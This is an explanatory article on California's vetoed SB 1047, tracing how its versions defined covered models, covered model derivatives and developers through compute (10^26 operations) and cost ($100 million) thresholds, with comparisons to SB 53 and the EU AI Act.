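# How California's SB 1047 defined covered models, covered model derivatives and developers

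## What SB 1047 was and the terms its definitions use

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it on 7 February 2024. Its sponsors were the advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, lists the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress among the bill's opponents. The Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly passed the final text by 48 to 16 on 28 August. The Senate had to vote again because the Assembly had amended the bill, and it agreed by 30 to 9 the next day. Governor Gavin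 Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, as the legislative tracker FastDemocracy (2024) records, mainly on the ground that its scope depended on a model's size and not on how people used it.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the enrolled (final) version of the bill sent to the Governor, would have placed most of its duties on the "developer" of a "covered model". Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test the model and guard against "critical harm". That term covered mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous criminal conduct by a model that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and harms of comparable gravity. Before release, the developer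 had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable such a harm, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. From 2026 it had to hire an outside auditor every year. It had to report any safety incident to the state Attorney General within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute, or up to 30 per cent for a repeat violation.

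Operators of very large computing clusters had lighter duties, chiefly to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. According to the sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, nobody else had any obligations, except that a developer's contractors could not retaliate against whistleblowers. A company therefore first needed to know whether it fell under the definitions.

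### Training, weights and operations

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. The enrolled text defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that "helps determine how inputs are transformed into outputs". The weights start out more or less random, and so does the output. Training consists of running data through the model, measuring how far each output falls from the desired one, and adjusting the weights to reduce the error. A large language model goes through this an enormous number of times. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited leaked specifications for GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, which put its training data at 13 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The committee warned that the leak might not be entirely reliable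 but thought the figure was roughly right.

SB 1047 measured training by counting the calculations involved. Its unit was the "integer or floating-point operation", a single calculation such as one multiplication. Integer operations work on whole numbers, and floating-point operations, according to the law firm Orrick (2024), work on numbers with decimals. The total over a whole training run is the model's training compute.

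SB 1047's computing threshold for a covered model was a total number of operations, however long the developer took to perform them. Orrick's note on the bill gives the threshold in FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second, which is a measure of a computer's speed.

The total was 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. If all eight billion people on Earth each did one sum per second without stopping, they would need about 400 million years to finish. The bill's other figure, for large-scale fine-tuning, was 3×10^25. Despite the leading 3, this is only 30 per cent of 10^26, because each step in the exponent is a factor of ten.

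The enrolled bill also defined a "computing cluster" as a set of networked machines theoretically able to perform at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at exactly that speed would take a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations, and about three and a half days to perform 3×10^25. Real training runs would take longer because they do not keep every chip at its theoretical maximum.

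Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of an already trained model using additional data, for instance to make a general model better at legal drafting. It usually takes far less compute than the original training. The committee noted OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. Compared with 13 trillion tokens, that is one part in 65 million. A fine-tuning run of 3×10^25 operations would be closer to training a large model than to what most people mean by fine-tuning.

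The bill used the term "post-training modification" for anything that altered a finished model's capabilities, including fine-tuning, connecting the model to tools or data, removing its safeguards, and building it into other software. When a company publishes an open-weight model, anyone can download and modify the weights, and the company can no longer switch those copies off. A law that puts duties on whoever made a model therefore has to specify who that is once other people have altered it.

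### Why the bill counted operations

Several of the duties applied "before beginning to initially train a covered model", so a company had to know before training whether its model would be covered. There was no model to test for capabilities yet, but the company could make a fair estimate of the training compute from the number of chips it planned to use, their speed and how long it meant to run them. It could then estimate the cost by multiplying the planned chip hours by a rental price.

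As Wiener introduced it in February, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) required a developer to determine before training whether it could reasonably rule out that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability. A developer that could make this "positive safety determination" was exempt from most of the bill's requirements. Later drafts renamed this a "limited duty exemption". The California Chamber of Commerce called it a catch-22, because a developer had to train the model in order to test it but could not train it until it had made the determination. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also found it confusing that developers had to judge a model "before it exists". Its amendments removed the exemption, leaving a question that a developer could answer from its own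 plans.

The February draft's definition of "covered model" had a similar difficulty. It included models trained with more than 10^26 operations and also models that one could reasonably expect to perform similarly on standard benchmarks. The second group is hard to identify in advance, and the 5 June version dropped it.

Orrick pointed out that President Biden's earlier executive order on AI used the same 10^26 figure for its reporting requirements. In June 2024 the committee estimated that the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of that amount, so the bill targeted the next generation of systems. Foley & Lardner (2024), another law firm, expected models to pass the threshold within a year.

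The number of operations used to train a model does not directly measure how dangerous it is. The committee acknowledged that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be capable of critical harm, and that models trained with 10^26 might prove harmless.

### The three definitions and how they fit together

In short form, and with the figures that were to apply until 2027, the enrolled text defines its three central terms as follows.

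- A covered model is an AI model whose training took more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or one that somebody made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million.
- A covered model derivative is a copy of a covered model, either unmodified or modified in one of the ways the bill lists, that is not itself a new covered model.
- A developer is the person who performs the initial training of a covered model, either from scratch or by fine-tuning on the scale just given. "Person" takes in individuals, companies and any other nongovernmental organisation.

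The definitions of "covered model derivative" and "developer" both depend on "covered model", because a derivative is a copy of a covered model and nobody can be a developer unless a covered model exists. The fine-tuning half of the "covered model" definition also requires an earlier covered model, so the first one has to be trained from scratch above the larger threshold.

Suppose computing power costs $75 million per 10^26 operations, and Company A spends $150 million to train a model from scratch with 2×10^26 operations. The model is a covered model, and A is its developer. A then publishes the weights.

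Company B downloads Company A's weights and runs the model unchanged. B's copy is a covered model derivative. B is not a developer, but A's duty to take reasonable care against critical harm extends to derivatives. A's duty to be able to shut down the model covers only the copies A controls, so it does not extend to B's. Company C fine-tunes the same weights with 4×10^25 operations, at a cost of $30 million. This makes C the developer of a new covered model.

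Company D trains its own model from scratch with 5×10^25 operations, for $37.5 million. D has no developer duties, even though it used more computing power than C, because the lower threshold applied only to fine-tuning a covered model.

The bill's supporters usually summarize these definitions by their spending thresholds. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Nathan Calvin explained that a person who spends less than $10 million on compute to fine-tune a covered model is not a developer "and thus has no obligations". The sponsors' section-by-section summary makes the same point. In June, the Assembly committee had written that the bill's requirements would apply only to models costing more than $100 million in computing power to train.

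The short version is right about who was left out. Each threshold had a compute test and a cost test, and a model had to meet both, so failing the cost test was enough to exclude it. The short version is less reliable about who was covered, because a developer could spend $120 million on a run that stayed below 10^26 operations and still have no covered model. It also leaves open whose prices set the cost, whether several smaller fine-tuning runs are added together, and how the bill treated a copy that someone had fine-tuned cheaply. The following sections check each of these points against the bill's wording.

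### The versions of the text

The definitions changed a good deal in seven months. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of SB 1047, from introduction to enrolment, eight of which matter for the definitions. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) analyses the 20 March version, which still had the benchmark test for covered models. The California Legislature's 5 June version added the $100 million figure. The largest rewrite of the definitions came from the Assembly privacy committee's hearing on 18 June and appeared in print two days later.

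| Date in 2024 | Stage | Importance for the definitions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Introduced | 10^26 operations or similar benchmark performance; a developer is anyone who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" a model |
| 20 March | Amended | Revised benchmark test |
| 5 June | Amended | $100 million cost test replaces the benchmark test; a fine-tune using more than 25 per cent of the original compute is no longer a derivative |
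| 20 June | Amended | Fine-tuning threshold of 3×10^25 operations; "covered model derivative" replaces "derivative model"; a developer is now whoever does the training; a state body may update the compute figures from 2027 |
| 3 July | Amended | The version in print until the August amendments |
| 19 August | Amended | $10 million cost test for fine-tuning, which Wiener's side had announced on 15 August |
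| 22 August | Amended | Last amendments before the final votes |
| 3 September | Enrolled | The text that both houses had passed, which reached the Governor on 9 September |

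## The compute test: more than 10^26 operations

Section 22602(e)(1)(A)(i) of the enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), sets out the first way an AI model can become a covered model. The model must be "trained using a quantity of computing power" above 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and must also meet the $100 million condition.

Any kind of AI model could meet the compute test. The bill defined artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments, which covers both chatbots and weather-forecasting models. The test narrowed the field by requiring more than 10^26 operations, a figure that the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) called out of reach for all but a handful of organisations.

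The word "trained" is awkward because it describes a finished model, while a developer's first duties applied before training began. A company therefore had to consider in advance whether its model would meet the definition once trained. Suppose a company plans a run of 9.5×10^25 operations but extends it to 1.05×10^26 because the model is still improving. The finished model meets the compute test, and the company has missed every duty that applied before training. The definition does not refer to the developer's intentions, and the list of developer duties has no rule for a run that exceeds its plan.

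The compute test also counted every operation equally, regardless of how many bits the numbers used. Multiplying two 8-bit integers, which can each take only 256 different values, counted the same as multiplying two 64-bit floating-point numbers, which each carry about 16 significant digits. Switching to a shorter format makes a training run faster and cheaper without changing the count. The bill's definition of a computing cluster used a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations per second, also without naming a format. AI chips typically perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the same machines could meet the definition when measured in one format and miss it in the other.

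A further ambiguity could change the total by a factor of two. Most of the arithmetic in training consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running sum, and chips do both in one step. Engineers conventionally count that step as two operations. On that convention, they estimate the training compute of a large language model roughly as:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

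For a model with 1.5 trillion weights and 13 trillion training tokens, the estimate is 1.17×10^26 operations, which is over the threshold. If each multiply-and-add counts as one operation, the estimate is 5.9×10^25, which is under it. The bill did not specify which method to use, but a court would probably have followed the engineers' convention.

### Where the number came from

The 10^26 threshold was already in federal policy when Wiener introduced SB 1047. President Biden's order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could pose serious risks to national security or public safety. Until the department decided which models companies had to report, the order covered those trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. As the technology-law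 blog Inside Global Tech noted, the order required reporting and red-teaming above that threshold. Red-teaming means testing a model by trying to make it misbehave. California imposed heavier duties at the same threshold, including a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

The order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. SB 1047 had no equivalent. A company that trained a DNA model with 10^24 operations would have had to report it to the Commerce Department but would have had no developer duties under the bill.

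Wiener justified the threshold to the Senate Judiciary Committee by arguing that the average performance of AI models rises predictably with training compute, and that the largest models so far had used only about 10^25 operations. He said safety tests suggested that those models did not yet have hazardous capabilities but showed warning signs that much larger ones might. Developers should therefore start testing for such capabilities once they went beyond 10^26. On this account, the threshold was about ten times the compute of the largest models already tested. Nobody had observed danger at 10^26, because nobody was thought to have trained a model that large.

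The committee's analysis describes the bill as focused on "frontier models" and gives GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini Ultra as examples. But if Wiener's estimate was right, none of the three would have met the compute test.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 through *Executive Order 14148* (2025). SB 1047 stated the 10^26 threshold itself instead of referring to the federal order, so the revocation would not have changed the compute test if Newsom had signed the bill.

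### The similar-performance clause

The test was wider in the February draft, which also covered models likely to match one above the threshold on the standard benchmarks for comparing leading models. That draft attached the words "in 2024" to the 10^26 figure. Another paragraph covered models that fell short on a particular benchmark but were "of otherwise similar general capability".

Read literally, "in 2024" limited the first part of the definition to models trained that year, which makes little sense in a law meant for future models. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explained in a footnote to its April analysis that the phrase had been left in the definition by mistake and that Wiener had agreed to remove it. The 16 April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) no longer has it there.

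The reference to 2024 stayed in the similar-performance clause, where it fixed the standard of comparison. From March, that clause covered a model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect "similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The standard was therefore the performance that 10^26 operations could produce with 2024 methods, however much compute later developers needed to match it.

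Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. Suppose the amount needed halves every year. Matching a 10^26 model of 2024 would then take 5×10^25 operations in 2025, 2.5×10^25 in 2026 and 1.25×10^25 in 2027. The clause would have covered all three later models, which a fixed threshold would miss despite their equal performance. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explained the clause as a way to handle algorithmic improvements, and the Senate committee described its purpose in similar terms.

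The clause would have been hard to use because a developer had to apply it before training. The developer would have had to choose the benchmarks, predict its own model's scores, and compare them with those of a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Wiener himself said no such model existed that spring, so the developer would have had to guess that model's scores too. The Senate committee found the definition unclear and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. Wiener promised to clarify it.

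A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained of "little to no certainty" about what the definition meant in practice and predicted that the thresholds would be obsolete within a year. The similar-performance clause was designed to keep the definition from going out of date, so removing it made the test more certain but worsened the obsolescence problem.

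Critics also worried about smaller companies because the clause could cover smaller models over time, according to *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, an article by MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation. The early drafts addressed this concern with the limited duty exemption. Under the April text, a developer could claim the exemption if its model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model already known to be harmless, and had no greater general capability. The developer still had to certify this to a state office under penalty of perjury, so a small company would not have escaped the bill entirely.

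In response to industry concerns, Wiener removed the clause in the 5 June amendments and added the $100 million condition. A model could previously be covered in either of two ways, but now it had to meet two requirements. The next day, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that "Where the law previously strengthened over time, now it weakens further." He was partly objecting to the dollar figure, but he also pointed out that gains in algorithmic efficiency would make the models outside the bill steadily stronger. He hoped the practical effect would be small, because he expected the biggest models to move well past the thresholds soon.

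The threshold would have stayed at 10^26 operations until 2027, when a state body could first have changed it, no matter how capable smaller models became. Only the drafts before June also covered models below the threshold with similar capabilities, but some descriptions of the bill still include them. The web page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, for example, lists "other models with similar capabilities" alongside those above 10^26 operations.

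### Which operations count

After the similar-performance clause was removed, coverage depended on the total number of operations used in training. The enrolled text had no rules for counting them, and its only guidance was the phrase "trained using". The counting method could therefore decide whether a model near 10^26 operations was covered. It hardly mattered for a company planning a run of 3×10^26 operations, which exceeded the threshold under any method.

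Training runs often fail. A company might use 3×10^25 operations on a run, abandon it because the model stops improving, and start again with different settings. If the second run takes 8×10^25, the company has used 1.1×10^26 operations in all, but the more natural reading is that the finished model was "trained using" 8×10^25, because the abandoned operations did not shape its weights. The answer is less clear when a run crashes and resumes from a saved copy, since some of its operations shaped the final weights and others had to be repeated.

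Developers often use an existing model to generate synthetic training data for a new one, and it is unclear whether the operations this takes count toward the new model's total. Generating 10 trillion tokens with a model of 500 billion weights takes about 10^25 operations, at roughly two operations per weight for each token. On a narrow reading, these operations are not training, because they run the old model and do not adjust the new one. On a broad reading, the developer used them to train the new model, because the data would not exist without them. The broad reading needs a limit, or the total for a small model trained on GPT-4's answers would also include all the operations OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

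Reinforcement learning usually comes after the main training run, called pretraining. The developer has the model attempt tasks, scores the attempts, and adjusts the weights so that successful behaviour becomes more likely. Producing the attempts and adjusting the weights both use computing power. If a model uses 9.5×10^25 operations for pretraining, 4×10^24 for adjustments and 4×10^24 for attempts, its total is 1.03×10^26. Without the attempts, the total is 9.9×10^25, which is below the threshold. Reinforcement learning was a small part of most training budgets when the Legislature debated SB 1047. It has grown since, so whether the attempts count would matter more today.

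Developers can also merge models, for example by averaging the weights of two models derived from the same original. Suppose training the original took 5×10^25 operations and two teams each trained their own copy with another 3×10^25, bringing the total for each copy to 8×10^25. Training the two copies took 1.1×10^26 operations combined, counting the shared original once, but averaging their weights takes almost no computing power and uses no training data. The bill did not specify whether the operations used to train both copies count toward the merged model's total.

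### Training in two stages

In the hardest case, which is also common, a company trains a model in stages that would meet the tests only if combined. For example, Company E trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and then trains it further with 2×10^25. Together the two stages take 1.1×10^26 operations. At $100 million per 10^26 operations, roughly what Foley & Lardner estimated in 2024, they cost $110 million, so the total meets both tests.

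If the two stages count as one "training", the result is a covered model, and E should have met the bill's requirements before the first stage began. If they count as two, E has no covered model, because the first stage is too small and the bill's separate rule for fine-tuning does not cover the second. That rule applies only to fine-tuning a model that is already covered, and only when the fine-tuning uses at least 3×10^25 operations.

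The documents give some support for treating the stages separately. The February draft listed "initiating additional training" among the things a person might do to a model after its training was complete. In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the 10^26 test applied to a new model "initially trained" at that scale, and described fine-tuning as additional training of an existing model. The enrolled definition also measures cost at "the start of training", as though training had only one start.

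The enrolled text gives some support to the other side because it defines fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a trained *covered* model or covered model derivative. E's first-stage model is neither, so the second stage is not "fine-tuning" in the bill's sense, and no other term separates it from ordinary training. Treating the stages separately would also make the threshold easy to avoid. A company could run six stages of 9×10^25 operations each, for a total of 5.4×10^26, and never have a covered model. A court would have had good reason to reject that result.

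Whether the two stages counted as one training would probably also have depended on what E planned and released. If E planned both stages from the beginning and released only the final model, it is hard to argue that training ended after the first. If E released the first model, sold it for a year and then decided to improve it, the case for two trainings is much stronger. But a company that learns only in the second year that the compute from both stages is counted together cannot go back and write a safety protocol before the first stage.

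### How SB 53 and the EU AI Act count

SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor bill, became law in September 2025. It keeps the 10^26 figure but has no test based on the cost of computing power. It applies only to foundation models, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes as models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The law would therefore not cover a specialised weather model, whatever its size.

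The statute also has the counting rule that SB 1047 lacked. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Company E's 9×10^25 and 2×10^25 operations add up to 1.1×10^26, so E has a "frontier model". The law also addresses the overshooting problem, because it defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. If E intends both stages from the start, it becomes a frontier developer when it begins the first.

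Crossing the compute threshold late is less of a problem under SB 53. One of its main duties is to publish a transparency report when releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model, so E could still comply after its second stage.

The statute counts operations cumulatively but does not expressly require the same company to have performed the original training run. If someone downloads an open-weight model trained with 9.9×10^25 operations and adds 2×10^24 more, the total is 1.01×10^26. On a literal reading, this person has made a frontier model while contributing about 2 per cent of the computing power.

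The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses a threshold one-tenth of California's for a different purpose. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, when its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. The Assembly committee estimated in 2024 that the most advanced models of the time had used about that much, so the European threshold was set at the level of existing models and California's at the level of the next generation.

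Under Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the European total includes computation for activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before release, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. A recital guides interpretation and isn't binding like an article, but this one clarifies several points that SB 1047 left to the developer.

| Computing power spent on | SB 1047, enrolled text | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
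|---|---|---|---|
| The main training run | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Further training by the same developer | Unclear | Counts | Counts if before release |
| Reinforcement learning | Unclear | Counts | Counts if before release |
| Generating synthetic data | Unclear | No express rule | Counts if before release |
| Abandoned runs | Unclear, probably excluded | No express rule | No express rule |
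| Company E's two stages | Covered model only if they are one training | Frontier model | Eleven times the threshold |

A model that exceeds the European figure is only presumed to pose systemic risk, and its company can argue that it does not. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, using criteria that include benchmark results. This power resembles the clause that Wiener removed in June 2024, except that a regulator makes the comparison and can do so once the model exists.

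## The cost test: more than $100 million at cloud prices

A model trained with more than 10^26 operations was a covered model only if that much computing power also cost more than $100 million. The California Legislature's enrolled text based the calculation on "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training", as the developer reasonably assessed them. Cloud compute is computing power that companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out, usually by the chip and the hour. In practice, then, the developer had to work out:

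cost = chip-hours needed for the training run × average rental price of a chip-hour

Wiener added this condition in the 5 June amendments. The California Legislature's text from that date includes the $100 million figure, the cloud prices and a yearly adjustment for inflation. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* instead presents the threshold as a change made on 3 July, and Foley & Lardner quotes the definition from the 3 July version.

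### What the developer had to add up

Only the cost of computing power counted. If a laboratory spent $60 million on compute, $50 million on researchers' salaries and $20 million on data, the model's cost under the bill would be $60 million, not $130 million. The cost test covered the same operations as the compute test, so any doubt about which operations to count affected both. For example, if an abandoned run was not part of the compute total, its cost was not counted either.

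A developer that owned its chips still had to calculate the cost of training at cloud prices. Suppose Company F buys 20,000 chips at $30,000 each and expects them to last four years. The chips cost about 86 cents per chip-hour, or roughly a dollar with electricity and upkeep, so a training run of 80 million chip-hours would cost F about $80 million. If the average cloud price is $2 an hour, the cost under the bill would be $160 million, which is above the $100 million threshold.

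F's own figure depends on how long it assumes the chips last. If it assumes two years, the purchase cost per hour doubles and the run costs it about $150 million. Using market prices removed this accounting choice and prevented companies from avoiding coverage under the bill by renting chips cheaply from a business partner or their own cloud division.

The word "average" left more room for interpretation. Cloud companies charge less per hour for a three-year commitment than for a one-week rental, and large customers negotiate unpublished discounts. The bill did not specify whether to average list prices or the prices customers actually paid, or whether to count only the type of chip the developer was using. A run of 60 million chip-hours would fall below the $100 million threshold at $1.50 per hour ($90 million) and above it at $2.50 ($150 million). Some companies also train on chips they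 designed themselves and may not rent out, so they would have had to find a comparable chip with a market price. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* does not include publishing an official cloud price among the three jobs it lists for the Government Operations Agency.

The bill was clearer about which date's prices to use. The 5 June version referred to prices "at the time of training", which could mean any point in a run lasting months. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection changed this to "the start of training". If the price was $2 when a run began and $1.20 when it ended, the developer would use $2 throughout. A company could therefore know the price before its first duties applied.

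The phrase "reasonably assessed" let the developer make the estimate, but if the Attorney General sued, a court could ask whether the assessment had been reasonable. A developer that used a sensible method and slightly underestimated the cost would probably have been safe. The compute test had no similar wording, so a company that honestly miscounted its operations had no such protection.

### Converting operations into dollars

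Meta has published enough about Llama 3.1 405B to do the calculation with real figures. This open-weight language model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that pretraining took 3.8×10^25 operations on 15.6 trillion tokens, which agrees with the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page that reproduces Meta's description of the models, gives the 405B model's training time as 30.84 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip.

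Dividing the operations by the hours gives about 1.23×10^18 operations per chip-hour. Pretraining may have run a little faster, because the hours could include later training that the operations figure leaves out. At 1.23×10^18 operations per chip-hour, 10^26 operations take about 81 million chip-hours, which cost about $160 million at $2 per chip-hour and $325 million at $4.

A cost of $100 million for 10^26 operations is one dollar per 10^18 operations. Each of Meta's chips performed 1.23×10^18 operations per hour, so the two thresholds are equivalent at a rental price of about $1.23 per chip per hour. Above that price, every run of more than 10^26 operations also costs more than $100 million, so the compute test alone decides coverage. Below it, the cost test decides, because a run can exceed 10^26 operations and still cost too little to be covered.

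Llama 3.1 405B would have cost about $62 million to train at $2 per GPU-hour and $123 million at $4. It meets the cost test at the higher price, but it isn't a covered model at either price because it used only 38 per cent of the required operations.

The result depends heavily on the assumed speed of the chips. Meta's average works out at 342 trillion operations per second, about 35 per cent of the 989 trillion that NVIDIA, the chip's maker, gives as its theoretical peak in a 16-bit number format. The 8-bit peak is 1,979 trillion. No large run gets close to 100 per cent of the peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other.

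A run that achieved 35 per cent of the 8-bit peak would perform about 2.47×10^18 operations per chip-hour, so 10^26 operations would cost about $81 million at $2 per chip-hour. The number format made no difference to the compute test, but it could halve the cost of a run and so leave a model outside the bill's coverage.

Chips can also run at a lower speed. Meta spent 7.0 million chip-hours on the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. If that model was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, the usual estimate gives 6.3×10^24 operations, or 0.9×10^18 per chip-hour. At that speed, 10^26 operations would cost about $220 million if each chip-hour cost $2.

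The table shows how speed and price combine. The last speed is for a hypothetical newer chip that does four times as much work per hour as Meta's H100s did.

| Operations per chip-hour | Price per hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations a model had to exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.23×10^18 (Llama 3.1 405B) | $1 | $81 million | 1.23×10^26 |
| 1.23×10^18 | $2 | $162 million | 10^26 |
| 1.23×10^18 | $4 | $325 million | 10^26 |
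| 2.47×10^18 (8-bit format) | $2 | $81 million | 1.23×10^26 |
| 2.47×10^18 | $4 | $162 million | 10^26 |
| 4.93×10^18 (newer chip) | $2 | $41 million | 2.46×10^26 |
| 4.93×10^18 | $4 | $81 million | 1.23×10^26 |

Estimates from 2024 of the cost of 10^26 operations fall on both sides of $100 million. Mowshowitz's post on the 5 June amendments cited rough calculations by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of $70 million, or $110 million on Nvidia's older A100 chips. Foley & Lardner's figure was about $100 million. On Clark's lower estimate, the cost test already decided coverage, because a model needed about 1.43×10^26 operations to reach $100 million. That estimate implies 70 cents per 10^18 operations. A chip rented at $2 an hour would have to do about 2.9×10^18 operations an hour to match it, more than twice Meta's speed.

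Clark also expected Nvidia's next chip, the B100, to reduce the cost much further. If it did, the cost test would be the one that matters for companies training on newer hardware today. By the same check as before, that would be true of the hypothetical chip in the table only if it rented for less than $4.93 an hour.

Clark's two estimates also show a problem with the wording. Suppose two companies each train a model with 1.2×10^26 operations at the same time, one renting A100s for $132 million and the other renting newer chips for $84 million. If each company uses the price of its own chips, only the first has a covered model. If "average market prices of cloud compute" means an average across all chips, both models are treated the same, but somebody has to decide how much weight each chip gets.

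### What happens as compute gets cheaper

A fixed sum buys more operations each year, so the cost test would have raised the amount of training needed for a model to be covered. Suppose 10^26 operations cost $100 million in 2024, the price halves every two years, and inflation is 3 per cent a year.

| Year | Price of 10^26 operations | Cost threshold | Operations that cost bought |
|---|---|---|---|
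| 2024 | $100 million | $100 million | 1.0×10^26 |
| 2026 | $50 million | $103 million | 2.1×10^26 |
| 2028 | $25 million | $109 million | 4.4×10^26 |
| 2030 | $12.5 million | $116 million | 9.3×10^26 |

By 2030, a company could train a model with nine times the original compute threshold without the model being covered. Most of the increase comes from cheaper computing, and inflation adds about 16 per cent.

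Mowshowitz complained that this made the dollar figure the real threshold. He wrote that the 10^26 requirement was "effectively" dead, and expected the price of that much compute to fall below $100 million before the end of 2024. The Assembly committee noted that if 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million, and models of that size proved broadly capable of critical harm, the Legislature might have to change the dollar figure, since the state agency could adjust only the compute thresholds.

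The effect would have reached the largest developers later. A run of 5×10^26 operations costs more than $100 million until the price of 10^26 operations falls to $20 million, which on the assumptions in the table would not happen until after 2028. Models some way behind the leaders would have dropped out of coverage first. That would have been a loss if a model's danger comes from what it can do rather than from being ahead of other models.

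The $100 million threshold would have changed every year from 1 January 2026 in line with the California Consumer Price Index for the year ending the previous 31 December, rounded to the nearest $100. With 3 per cent annual inflation, it would have become $103 million in 2026 and about $106.1 million in 2027. The index measures what households pay for things like rent and food, so it could rise while the price of computing fell.

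The inflation clause adjusted "the dollar amount in this subdivision", in the singular, which made sense on 5 June, when the subdivision had only one. The enrolled version also included the $10 million figure for fine-tuning. A court would presumably have adjusted both amounts. But the bill repeated the $10 million figure in its separate definition of a covered model derivative, which had no inflation clause, so the two figures would have diverged over time.

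### Why the cost test was there

The cost test was meant to reassure smaller companies. MultiState reports that Wiener said the amended bill focused on "well-resourced developers of the largest and most powerful frontier models". The Assembly committee told critics that the bill would not create "exorbitant costs for startups". Mowshowitz disliked the change but agreed that nobody could still claim the bill would affect academics or small businesses.

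At the prices and speeds of Meta's run, any model that met the compute test would also have met the cost test. The cost test protected developers in case training became cheaper. If the cost of 10^26 operations one day fell to $10 million, a start-up training a model that was by then ordinary would, without the cost test, have had to write a safety protocol and hire an auditor. The Legislature could instead have relied on the agency to raise the compute threshold in time, but a dollar figure in the statute did not depend on the agency acting.

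The drawback of that guarantee was that outsiders could not easily check the test. A developer just above 10^26 operations could pick a low but defensible cloud price, assume efficient chips and conclude that it had no covered model. It would then have no duty to publish a protocol or send the Attorney General a statement of compliance, so the state might never learn of the calculation.

A developer could lower its cost estimate only so far. The lowest figures come from assuming that chips run at their theoretical peak. At the H100's 16-bit peak, 10^26 operations take only 28 million chip-hours and cost $56 million at $2 an hour, about a third of the cost at Meta's speed. That is hard to call a reasonable assessment, because a customer pays for every hour it rents, including hours when the chips are waiting. For larger runs, the choice of speed makes no difference. With 3×10^26 operations,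 the cost is $169 million at peak speed and $487 million at Meta's, so the model is covered either way.

Mowshowitz acknowledged that developers now needed the market price of compute to tell exactly where the threshold was, but he had little sympathy for a company that went past 10^26 operations and complained about having to leave a margin. A cautious company near the threshold could have complied.

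### Compute cost as the base for penalties

The bill also used cloud prices to cap civil penalties, at 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a model whose training compute cost $162 million, the caps were $16.2 million and $48.6 million.

Before 5 June the base was the cost of developing the model, excluding labour. That would have included data and other expenses, and the court would have had to rely on the developer's accounts. Mowshowitz welcomed the change as a way to avoid "Hollywood Accounting", the film industry's practice of arranging the books so that a successful film appears to make no money. The Assembly committee's summary of 18 June still describes the old base, although the text the committee was analysing no longer used it.

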